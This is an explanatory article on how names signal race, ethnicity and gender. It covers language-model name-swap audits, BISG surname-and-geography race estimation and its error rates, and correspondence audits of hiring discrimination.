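# How language models infer race, ethnicity and gender from names, and when the inference biases their outputs

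## Names, group membership and language models: the basic ideas

Most societies give boys and girls different names, and families pass down surnames, so a reader can usually guess a person's gender from their name alone, and sometimes their race or ethnicity. Demographers use names to estimate these characteristics when records omit them. Social scientists use names to detect discrimination through correspondence audits, in which they send employers matched applications that differ in a signal such as the name. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text full of names, and people now give them résumés, letters and questions that include names. A model may therefore make the same guesses as a human reader, and those guesses may change its answers.

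Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, two versions of an HR administrator's résumé. In one version the applicant is Mrs. Emily Walker, with the pronouns she/her, the adjective "understanding" and the job phrase "people manager". In the other he is Mr. Ryan Allen, with he/him, "technical" and "technical lead". Both versions list the same jobs, schooling and skills in the same words. Acting as a recruiter, the model estimated a salary, ranked ten job titles and wrote a short recommendation for each version.

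If the two sets of answers differ by more than the model's ordinary variation from run to run, the applicant's experience cannot be the reason. The name might not be the reason either, because the honorific, pronouns, adjective and job phrase changed with it, and "Mrs." also signals that the applicant is married. Keita and colleagues combined these cues on purpose, because a real résumé contains several of them, and ran a separate comparison in which the descriptive wording stayed the same. A name-swap audit changes only the name. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), researchers wrote 211 short biographical texts with a slot for a name, then gave models pairs of texts about people of the same gender in which only the name differed. A name cue is a name that a researcher places in a text to suggest race, ethnicity or gender.

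### A name as evidence

The information a name carries about group membership is a conditional probability, P(group | name), where the bar means "given". It is the share of people with that name who belong to the group.

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes a surname list, a table that gives the share of each surname's bearers in each racial or ethnic group. The bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers the 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names with at least 100 bearers. According to its *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people with the surname Garcia chose Hispanic on their census form. In the 2010 figures in the bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 98% of people with the surname Xiong are Asian, almost 98% of Yoders are White, and more than 87% of Washingtons are Black.

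Other surnames don't clearly indicate one group. *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?* reproduces the 2020 census shares for Lee: 43.9% Asian or Pacific Islander, 33.2% White, 15.3% Black, and smaller shares for other groups. Assigning every Lee to the largest group would therefore misclassify more than half of them.

It is easy to confuse P(group | name) with its reverse, P(name | group). Nearly all Garcias are Hispanic, but most Hispanic people are not Garcias: the ten commonest surnames among Hispanic Americans together cover only 14.2% of them. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

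P(group | name) = P(name | group) × P(group) / P(name)

The term P(group) is the group's share of the population, so the inference depends on where the person lives. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 members of group A have a certain surname, against 1 in every 10,000 members of group B. In a city of 200,000 people, half A and half B, 200 people in A and 10 in B have the surname, so someone with it has a 95% probability of belonging to A. In a city with the same size and naming customs, but where A makes up only 5% of the population, 20 people in A and 19 in B have the surname, and the probability drops to 51%. Demographers use this dependence in Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname shares with the make-up of a person's neighbourhood.

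The same arithmetic probably explains part of why first names are a poor guide to who is Black. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled the racial and ethnic shares for 4,250 first names from US mortgage applications. The shares are a good guide to which applicants are White, but most Black applicants have first names with a Black share below 20%. When a group is a small part of the population, most people with a given name can belong to other groups, even if the group's members favour that name.

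Naming customs differ between countries. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Andrea and Nicola, which tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Names in South India often indicate caste. Many Chinese names indicate gender in Chinese characters but not in Latin letters. The relevant groups also differ. In the tests for *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), the prompts offer a model the race categories of US voter files for American names, religious sects for names from Lebanon, and castes or ethnic groups elsewhere. A probability that someone belongs to a group is therefore meaningful only for a specified country and set of categories.

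What a name indicates about a person also changes over time, especially for gender. *Jane, John … Leslie?* (Blevins and Mullen, 2015) used US birth records to show that about 92% of the Leslies born in 1900 were boys, while girls made up 52% of those born in 1950 and about 96% of those born in 2000. P(female | Leslie) therefore depends on birth year, and without one, the best available estimate is an average over the plausible years. A census averages over everyone alive, which is why the most popular first names in the 2020 census hardly overlap with the names that parents gave to babies in 2020. A recruiter or a model reading a Leslie's résumé should make a different guess about gender if the graduation date is 1965 than if it is 2022.

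### Self-reported, perceived and inferred group

Even for a given country and year, "the group a person belongs to" can mean different things. Suppose a mortgage applicant named Robert Lee considers himself Black and ticks that box on the form. Black is his self-reported group. A clerk who sees only his name on a letter takes him for a White man, so White is his perceived group, the one a reader assigns. A program that looks up his surname and picks the most common group among people with that name classifies him as Asian or Pacific Islander. This is his inferred group, the one a statistical method or model assigns. With the 2000 census table, in which White was still the largest group for Lee at 40.1%, the same program would have classified him as White.

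Real records mix these meanings. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, requires mortgage lenders to report the race and ethnicity that applicants state (*Appendix B to Part 1003*). If someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender must fill in the answer "on the basis of visual observation or surname" and mark it as such. If someone applying by post or online declines, the lender reports the information as missing. One column of a mortgage database can therefore contain some applicants' own answers and loan officers' judgments about others.

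*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that race is several variables, which can differ for the same person and are associated with different outcomes, so researchers should measure the one that fits the process they are studying. For discrimination by name, that variable is the perceived group, because an employer who rejects an application over the name acts on the group they perceive, whatever group the applicant would report. When a language model replaces the employer, the relevant variable is the group the model infers, if it infers one at all. Emily Walker has no self-reported group because she is invented. Comparing a model's inferences with self-reports can show how accurate they are, but a model can discriminate whether or not its inference is accurate.

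Gautam and colleagues make roughly the same moral distinction. They reject any attempt to infer a real person's identity from a name, because nobody can measure the error without asking the people concerned, and because the errors most harm people whose names or identities do not fit the standard tables. Non-binary people are the clearest case, since most name data record only male and female. They accept studying what a model associates with a name. They call tests with imaginary people only "marginally acceptable" because, although no real person loses any dignity, the tests still reinforce the folk belief that names and identities correspond. That harm is real, but it seems worth accepting when the alternative is not knowing how a hiring tool treats applicants.

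### What a language model does with a name

A language model receives a name as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as a string of letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. Common names are often a single token, while rarer ones are split into several. The split also depends on the model. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives the example of "Nancy", which is a single token in BERT, an early Google model, and two tokens, "N" and "ancy", in OpenAI's GPT-2.

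Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model updates every token's numbers using other tokens in the text, so the numbers for "Walker" come to reflect the "Emily" before it and perhaps the "Mrs." before that. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. If a model represents gender or race, it does so as a pattern across many of these numbers. None of them is labelled, so researchers have to search for the pattern.

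A text-generating model uses the numbers in its last layer to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it is the next piece of text. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The model produces a salary estimate this way, one token at a time. A name affects the estimate only by shifting these probabilities, and a small shift may not change which token is picked.

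Training sets the values that produce all of this. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from very large collections of it. Names pick up most of their associations here, because the words that surround Garcia in books and web pages are not quite the words that surround Yoder. A model fresh from this stage continues text; it does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning changes that. As *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets it out, each training example pairs an instruction I with a completion C, the sequence of tokens C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that the model should produce in response. Training raises the probability of the whole completion, which is a product over its tokens:

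P(C | I) = P(C₁ | I) × P(C₂ | I, C₁) × … × P(Cₙ | I, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

After training on enough such pairs, the model answers questions, writes summaries and acts as a recruiter on request. Developers usually add further rounds of training.

Instruction tuning also affects what a model will say about people. Suitable examples can train it to decline when a user asks for a stranger's race, but its activations may still carry information about the person's group. Elicited inference is a judgement that a model gives when asked, while latent inference is information that it forms without being asked and need not state. Detecting latent inference requires experiments on the activations themselves.

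### From name to output

People run name-swap audits because they suspect that a language model infers a group from a name, associates that group with certain traits or roles, and changes its output as a result. For example, a model might infer from "Emily" that Emily Walker is a woman, and estimate a lower salary for her because its training texts associate women with supportive work more than with technical work.

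Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. A model might label Garcia as Hispanic whenever a user asks, but associate nothing with that label that affects how it assesses an accountant's résumé. A high score at guessing race from names is therefore not evidence of bias. Or the association might exist and appear when a user requests a character sketch, but leave the salary estimate unchanged because the estimate depends on the accountant's ten years of experience and professional licence. So equal salaries in one test do not show that the model inferred nothing from the names.

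A name can also change a model's output for reasons other than group membership. In the plainest case, from An and Rudinger, a model that gives 1723 as Adam Smith's birth year and 1894 as Bessie Smith's is correctly responding to two individuals. The form of the name may matter too. Tokenizers more often keep White names and male names whole, so a model that handled split names differently for purely mechanical reasons would appear to respond to race or gender. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) treats popularity as a factor separate from age, gender and race. Names also convey class. Gautam and colleagues note that people in Germany associate Kevin with a lower social class, so a reader who gives someone named Kevin a lower rating need not have any ethnic group in mind. A name's accompanying signals are class, age, familiarity and anything else it conveys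 besides the group under study.

A difference in a model's outputs for two names therefore shows that the name mattered, but not why. Someone who wants to repair the model needs to know whether the cause is tokenization or a stereotype. But the cause may make little difference to the applicants. An and Rudinger say that even if tokenization were the main cause, the unequal treatment of groups would remain a fairness problem, though one with a possible technical fix.

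The chain raises three questions. How do models infer a group from a name, and do they do it when nobody asks them to? When does the inference lead to prejudice in what a model writes or decides, and when does it have no effect or even help the user? And how should researchers choose a test's names, task and number of repetitions so that a gap between Emily's salary and Ryan's can count as evidence of bias?

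## How demographers estimate race and ethnicity from surnames

Demographers were estimating ethnicity from names decades before language models existed. They can check their estimates against the race that people report on census forms and voter registrations, so they know fairly precisely how well a surname predicts race and for which groups the prediction is unreliable.

### From lists to tables

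The first tools were lists of surnames. David Word, a demographer at the Census Bureau, helped build a list of Spanish surnames for the 1980 census and a new one in the 1990s. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) mentions similar lists for American Jews (1983), Asian Americans (2000), and South Asian and Chinese patients in health records (2010). Researchers often used such lists as filters, counting everyone with a listed surname as a member of the group and everyone else as a non-member. A filter misses members with unlisted names, such as a Hispanic woman who took her husband's English surname. It also treats all listed names alike, even though Lee is much weaker evidence than Nguyen that someone is Asian.

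Demographers can solve that last problem with a table showing what share of people with each surname belong to each racial or ethnic group. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026), the bureau's modern series of name tables began with the 1990 census, though the first tables came from a follow-up survey. The 2000 tables used the full census. For these, Word, Coleman and colleagues, in *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, tallied the names of almost 270 million people and gave racial and ethnic shares for 151,671 surnames. They counted anyone who reported being Hispanic as Hispanic, whatever their race, and divided everyone else among five racial categories. The 2020 tables, released in April 2026, add racial shares for first names.

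The tables identify some groups much better than others. Word and colleagues ranked the 1,000 most common surnames by how concentrated each was in a single group. The tenth most Hispanic surname, Vazquez, was 94.5% Hispanic, and the tenth most Asian, Tran, was 95.6% Asian or Pacific Islander. The percentages dropped quickly for Black Americans, from 89.9% for Washington to 75.2% for Jefferson, 53.0% for Jackson, and 48.8% for the tenth name, Joseph. Only nine of the 1,000 surnames had a Black majority, and by the table's counts, only about 2% of Black Americans had one of them. Williams was more common among Black people than all nine combined, but slightly more White people than Black people had it.

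Surnames identify Hispanic and Vietnamese Americans more reliably than Black Americans, mostly for historical reasons. Spanish and Vietnamese surnames came with immigrants whose languages few other Americans shared. Most Black Americans descend from people enslaved in an English-speaking country, and they share English surnames with White Americans.

### Adding the neighbourhood

Black and White Americans often live in different places, so the address that BISG takes into account can supply information that a surname lacks. Write r for a group, s for a surname and g for a place. The target is P(r | s, g), the probability that a person with surname s who lives in g belongs to r. By the definition of conditional probability,

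P(r | s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(s, g)

P(s) and P(s, g) are the same for every group, so they only rescale the answers. The difficult term is P(g | r, s). For Black people named Jackson, it is the share who live in one particular neighbourhood, and no public table contains it. BISG substitutes P(g | r), the share of all Black Americans who live there, which the census does provide. The substitution is valid if surname and place are independent within each group, meaning that Black Jacksons are spread across the country in the same way as Black Americans in general. Then

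P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the product for every group and divides each product by their sum. Bayes' rule also allows a more convenient form, because P(g | r) is proportional to P(r | g) / P(r):

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) / P(r)

The surname share is multiplied by a ratio that shows how over-represented the group is in the neighbourhood, compared with the country.

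The table below applies this formula to someone with the surname Jackson. The surname and national shares are Word and colleagues' figures for 2000, but the two neighbourhoods, Oakfield and Milltown, are invented. All figures are percentages.

| Group | All Jacksons | US population | Oakfield residents | A Jackson in Oakfield | Milltown residents | A Jackson in Milltown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
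| White | 41.9 | 69.8 | 80.0 | **63.9** | 30.0 | 8.0 |
| Black | 53.0 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 45.0 | **89.4** |
| Hispanic | 1.5 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 1.1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Two or more races | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

In Oakfield, the White product is 41.9 × 80.0 / 69.8 = 48.0 and the Black product is 53.0 × 5.0 / 11.8 = 22.5. The six products add up to 75.1, so a Jackson there has a 48.0 / 75.1 = 64% probability of being White. In Milltown, the same surname gives an 89% probability of being Black. With these surname shares, a Jackson is more likely to be Black than White anywhere with fewer than about 7.5 White residents per Black resident. The surname shares are fairly stable. NameCensus' *Jackson Last Name Popularity, Meaning and Origin* gives 53.0%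 Black and 39.9% White for 2010, close to the 53.0% and 41.9% used here.

The address matters so much for Jackson because people with that surname are split almost evenly by race. It matters far less for Garcia. The same calculation gives a Garcia in Oakfield an 86% probability of being Hispanic, although Hispanic people make up only 8.5% of the neighbourhood.

### Accuracy by group

Several Southern states ask people for their race when they register to vote, so predictions can be checked against voters' own answers. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, used the voter files of six of these states, with about 38 million voters. Without using the self-reported race, they predicted each voter's race from their name and census block (the smallest area for which the census publishes counts) and assigned the most probable label. They used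 both standard BISG and their own version, fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG). The table shows the percentage of each self-reported group that received a wrong label.

| Self-reported group | Standard BISG, census surnames | fBISG, census surnames | fBISG, first, middle and last names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Black | 27.5 | 20.9 | 17.8 |
| Hispanic | 19.4 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
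| Asian | 49.9 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Other | 95.2 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| All voters | 16.7 | 13.2 | 12.0 |

The overall error of 16.7% mostly reflects White voters, who are nearly two-thirds of the sample. Standard BISG misclassifies half of Asian voters, but they are under 2% of the sample, so misclassifying all of them would raise the overall error by less than one percentage point. Standard BISG also labels about a quarter of all voters who are not White as White. Every version misclassifies nearly everyone in the "Other" row, which includes Native Americans and people of more than one race.

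### Zero counts and missing names

Part of the problem for Asian voters comes from zero counts in the census. If the census counted no Asian residents on a block, P(Asian | g) is zero, so the estimated probability that a resident there is Asian is also zero, however distinctive the surname. These counts are often wrong for a given resident, because people move, the census misses some people, and the bureau may deliberately add errors to protect privacy. Imai and colleagues found that 20% of Asian voters in the six states lived on blocks where the 2010 census had recorded no Asian people, while only 1% of White voters lived on blocks where it had recorded no White people.

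fBISG corrects this by treating the census count as a noisy measurement. It adds 1 to every group's count on every block, plus the number of other voters on the block whom the model currently assigns to that group. Since those assignments depend on one another, the software repeatedly redraws them one voter at a time and averages the results. For example, suppose the census found 40 people on a block, all White. Standard BISG gives a Garcia who lives there no chance of being Hispanic. Adding 1 to each of five groups changes the White share to 41/45 and each of the others to 1/45. Garcia's probability of being Hispanic then rises from zero to 62%, using the 2000 surname shares and ignoring the other voters' assignments.

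About 10% of the population has a surname too rare to appear in the census tables. For these people, standard software substitutes the national shares P(r) for P(r | s). The substituted P(r) cancels the P(r) already in the formula and leaves P(r | g), so the prediction depends on the address alone.

The tenth of the country with unlisted surnames appears to be disproportionately Hispanic. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, checked two million voters in Florida and North Carolina against the 2020 tables. About 31% of the voters with unlisted surnames were Hispanic, compared with 10% of those with listed ones. Double surnames probably explain some of this difference. Martinez and Vega are both common, but the Census Bureau treats a name such as Martinez-Vega as one string, and few people share it.

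Using more names improves the estimates. Imai and colleagues added surnames, first names and middle names from the voter files to the tables, always leaving out the state they were testing. A first name enters the formula as another factor, P(first name | r), assuming that first names and surnames are independent within each group. First names are especially useful for telling Black from White voters with the same surname, and the share of Black voters who were mislabeled fell from 20.9% to 17.8%.

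Dasanaike and Imai go further by using text embeddings. An embedding model, which is related to the models behind chatbots, converts each name into 1,024 numbers, so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar numbers. Dasanaike and Imai trained a small neural network to predict the census shares of listed surnames from these numbers, then applied it to unlisted surnames. A second version uses the full name and was trained on two million voters in four other states, so it can capture patterns in how first names and surnames combine, which the independence assumption rules out. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG estimates of the Hispanic share of a census tract were off by 12.2 percentage points on average. The surname network reduced this error to 9.6 points and the full-name version to 3.0. In Florida the improvement was smaller, from 8.1 to 5.3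 points with full names. They attribute this to the training states having fewer Hispanic voters than Florida. The full-name model may therefore not transfer well to places unlike the South.

Other classifiers don't use tables. In 2018, Sood and Laohaprapanon released ethnicolr, a program whose neural network processes a name letter by letter. They trained it on Florida voters, and Parasurama later adapted a language model to the same task. These programs can classify names that no table lists. But they don't use addresses, and the predictions of a network trained on Florida voters reflect Florida's mix of groups. Researchers also typically take a single label from these programs instead of a probability.

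Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) tested name-based tools on scholars in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. They surveyed 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared their own answers with the output of four tools for race or ethnicity and four for gender. Error rates differed between groups of scholars, as they do between groups of voters. A tool that is fairly accurate on average can therefore still distort a researcher's comparisons between groups.

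### When surname and place are related

BISG's independence assumption is false for broad categories. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2024) gives the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more often Chinese. Imai and colleagues give the example of Santos, which may belong to Hispanic families in one area and to Brazilian Americans in another. The census classifies Brazilian Americans as non-Hispanic White.

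Greengard and Gelman calculated every term in the formula from the same voter file that they then tested it on. This ruled out errors from outdated counts or missing surnames, so any remaining error had to come from the independence assumption. In Florida, BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least 25% in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties.

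A correction called raking starts from the number of voters that BISG predicts for each combination of surname, county and group. It scales each group's numbers so that the group's statewide total matches a large government survey. Then it scales the numbers for each surname in each county so that they add up to the number of registered voters with that surname there. The second step changes the statewide totals, so the procedure repeats both steps until both sets of totals match. In a test with 2020 data, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. Raking needs a full list of who lives where, which a voter file provides but a bank's loan records don't.

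Argyle and Barber showed in 2024 that BISG's errors also vary with neighbourhood income, and that it overstates the White share in wealthy areas. The Oakfield example suggests why. When a Black professional named Jackson moves to a mostly White suburb, the surname is ambiguous and the address raises the estimated probability that the person is White. A study of lending or health that relies on such labels would count some of the best-off Black people as White, which could make the gap between the groups look wider than it is.

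Dasanaike and Imai argue that most of this pattern comes from the way BISG handles unlisted surnames. When they replaced the uninformative national shares for these surnames with predictions from embeddings, errors for Black and Hispanic voters in rich areas fell a good deal. But for listed surnames such as Jackson, they found only modest gains from using the full name. Their explanation is probably right for people with rare names, but the income problem seems likely to remain for most Black Americans.

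### Estimates without a table

Few countries publish anything like the US surname tables, and the US tables do not separate groups such as Chinese and Japanese Americans. Chasalow and colleagues designed list-powered BISG (ℓBISG) for these cases. It needs only a list of typical names for each group, without frequencies, and a language model can write the lists.

A list alone is a poor guide to probability. The model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. ℓBISG therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters of similar names, and works out what each cluster indicates from geography. Suppose that group X makes up 10% of one district and 60% of another, and that names from a certain cluster belong to 3% of residents in the first district and 13% in the second. If a is the share of X with such names and b is the share of everyone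 else, then

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.03

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.13

The only solution is a = 21% and b = 1%. By Bayes' rule, a person with one of these names has a 70% probability of belonging to X in the first district (0.1 × 0.21 / 0.03) and a 97% probability in the second. The method needs at least as many districts as groups, and the mix of groups has to vary enough between districts. It still assumes that names and places are independent within each group, so the Fort Lee problem applies too.

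Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on Florida and North Carolina voters, on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese residents separately, and on Lebanon's 2018 voter registry, which records religious sect. They found that it was about as accurate as standard BISG where both methods can run, and that it also performed well where standard BISG cannot.

### Estimating a share and labelling a person

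Labeling each person with their most likely group can produce wrong totals, even when the probabilities are accurate. If the table's probabilities are correct, about 639 of 1,000 people named Jackson in Oakfield are White and about 299 are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives those totals without classifying any individual, whereas labeling each person with the most likely group counts all 1,000 as White.

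Chasalow and colleagues used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate the probability that each Florida voter belonged to each racial or ethnic group. They then estimated the composition of the electorate in two ways. Assigning each voter a single label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

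Labels also shrink the disparities that researchers are usually looking for. Suppose that a bank denies loans to 20% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 10% of the people labelled Black are really White, and 15% of the people labelled White are really Black. The denial rate among people labelled Black is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, and among people labelled White it is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% = 11.5%. The gap appears to be 7.5 points. Chasalow and colleagues prove the general rule for two groups within one area:

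estimated gap = true gap × (1 − m₁ − m₀)

m₁ and m₀ are the shares of people in each labelled group whose label is wrong, 10% and 15% in this example. The rule assumes that denials don't depend on surname once race and place are known. It holds even if the probabilities behind the labels are exactly right, so better name data reduces the bias only by reducing wrong labels.

Weighting each applicant by their probabilities doesn't fully solve this. Every Jackson in Oakfield has the same 30% probability of being Black, so a weighted average assigns Black and White Jacksons there the same denial rate and hides any difference between them. BIRDiE, a method McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the group rates that best explain the outcomes across different surnames. With only two groups, for example, a bank might deny 11% of applicants whose surname and address imply a 10% probability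 of being Black, and 16% of those with a 60% probability. Denial rates of 10% for White applicants and 20% for Black applicants fit both figures. But BIRDiE assumes that the surname has no effect of its own on the decision. A lender who turns people down because their surname sounds Black breaks this assumption, since this also hurts White applicants with that surname. BIRDiE is therefore better suited to finding disparities in general than to finding discrimination by name.

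### Who uses these estimates now

Researchers use BISG to study health care, voter turnout and policing, usually because their records don't include race. It also has legal and commercial uses. Greengard and Gelman write that US authorities relied partly on BISG estimates to reach a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial over racially biased lending, and that a federal appeals court upheld the method's use in voting rights cases. They also note that Meta announced a system based on BISG to reduce racial bias in how it delivers advertisements.

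Federal demand for estimates of borrowers' race has weakened. Many of these analyses supported claims of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a policy can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Statistical estimates of race are much less useful to an agency that looks only for intent. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

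Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and New Jersey recently adopted detailed disparate-impact rules for lending, housing and employment, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). California's legislature has also passed a bill that would let the state step up its enforcement of fair-lending law, according to Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

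## How correspondence audits use names to detect discrimination

In a correspondence audit, researchers invent applicants, put a randomly chosen name on each application and compare the reply rates for the different sets of names. Discrimination is harder to isolate in data on real applicants. A bank's records may show that it turns down more Black applicants than White ones, but the two groups also differ in income and credit history, and the lender knows more about each applicant than a researcher does. Employers likewise see things in a job application that no survey records.

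Earlier audits sent pairs of trained testers, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply in person. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that training cannot make two people identical. The testers also knew the study's purpose. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, recounts that trainers in one prominent series of audits told testers about the "pervasive problem of discrimination" before sending them out. Correspondence audits send written applications instead, so a tester's manner or expectations cannot affect the results.

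Audits randomly send the same résumé to some employers under a White name and to others under a Black name, so over thousands of applications both sets of names come with the same average schooling and experience, apart from chance differences. A significance test shows how often chance alone would produce a callback gap as large as the one observed.

Many audits send each employer several applications. Others send only one, which makes employers less likely to notice the experiment and wastes less of their time. *London Calls?*, for example, sent one application in response to each of 3,195 British job advertisements.

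### Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment

The best-known correspondence audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They altered the résumés of real job seekers, sending Boston résumés to Chicago employers and Chicago résumés to Boston employers. For names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not perceive as Black.

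Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and each pair had one Black name and one White name. Because names were assigned randomly, the two groups had similar qualifications. In both, 72% of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years under White names and 7.83 under Black names.

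Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and one with a Black name about 15. A White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

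The result is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one employer. No applicant got a callback for 83% of the advertisements. Employers favoured White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and Black applicants for 3.5%. Some of those differences must be due to chance, since an employer who ignores names will still sometimes call one applicant and not another.

Individual names also varied a great deal, as these callback percentages show.

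| Group signalled | All names | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White women | 9.9 | Emily, 7.9 | Kristen and Carrie, 13.1 |
| Black women | 6.6 | Aisha, 2.2 | Ebony, 9.6 |
| White men | 8.9 | Todd, 5.9 | Brad, 15.9 |
| Black men | 5.8 | Rasheed, 3.0 | Jermaine, 9.6 |

An experiment using only Emily and Ebony would have shown a callback gap in Ebony's favour, while one using only Brad and Rasheed would have shown a gap of 13 percentage points against Rasheed. Much of this variation is probably noise. Each man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés, compared with about 200 for each woman's name. With a true callback rate of 8.9%, chance alone would spread the observed rates for men's names between roughly 2% and 16%. Black women's names were the only group in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found differences too large to attribute to chance.

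### Differences between employers

Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran an audit large enough to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large firms, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. They aimed to send eight applications for each job, in pairs with one Black and one White name. They used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's nine.

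Firms contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days. Adjusted for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. The earlier experiment found a 50% gap, but the two gaps are fairly close in percentage points. Most of the contrast between 9% and 50% comes from the higher overall contact rate in the later experiment. Other recent US audits found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points.

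The gap varied widely across firms, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which they expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) later used the same data to grade 97 firms, and estimated an average gap of 24% at those with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best.

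The average gender gap hid discrimination by individual firms. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. Similarly, Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US audits with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall but important differences between occupations.

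In the larger experiment, with over 1,000 applications per first name, Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between names of the same race and gender. Their report card analysis suggests that contact rates cluster around two values, one for White names and one for Black names. Small differences between individual names could still exist, but employers seem to have responded mainly to the group a name signalled.

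### Results across countries and over time

*Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* pooled 97 field experiments from nine countries in Europe and North America and found significant discrimination against non-White natives in all nine. The level of discrimination differed strongly between countries. Discrimination against White immigrants was low.

Gaps in callbacks have not generally shrunk over time. In *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Quillian and Lee (2022) examined 90 studies from six Western countries, with about 174,000 applications. They measured how many applications a minority applicant must send, for every one sent by a majority applicant, to expect the same number of callbacks. Across all the studies, this ratio rose by only 0.01% a year, effectively no change. Discrimination fell in France, from a very high level, and rose in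 the Netherlands. It also rose in the 2000s against people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa. The published version of the paper reached the same overall conclusion, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

Hiring discrimination can rise and fall over shorter periods even when its long-run trend is flat. Lippens found that hiring discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe increases when jobs are scarce, but found no such pattern in North America.

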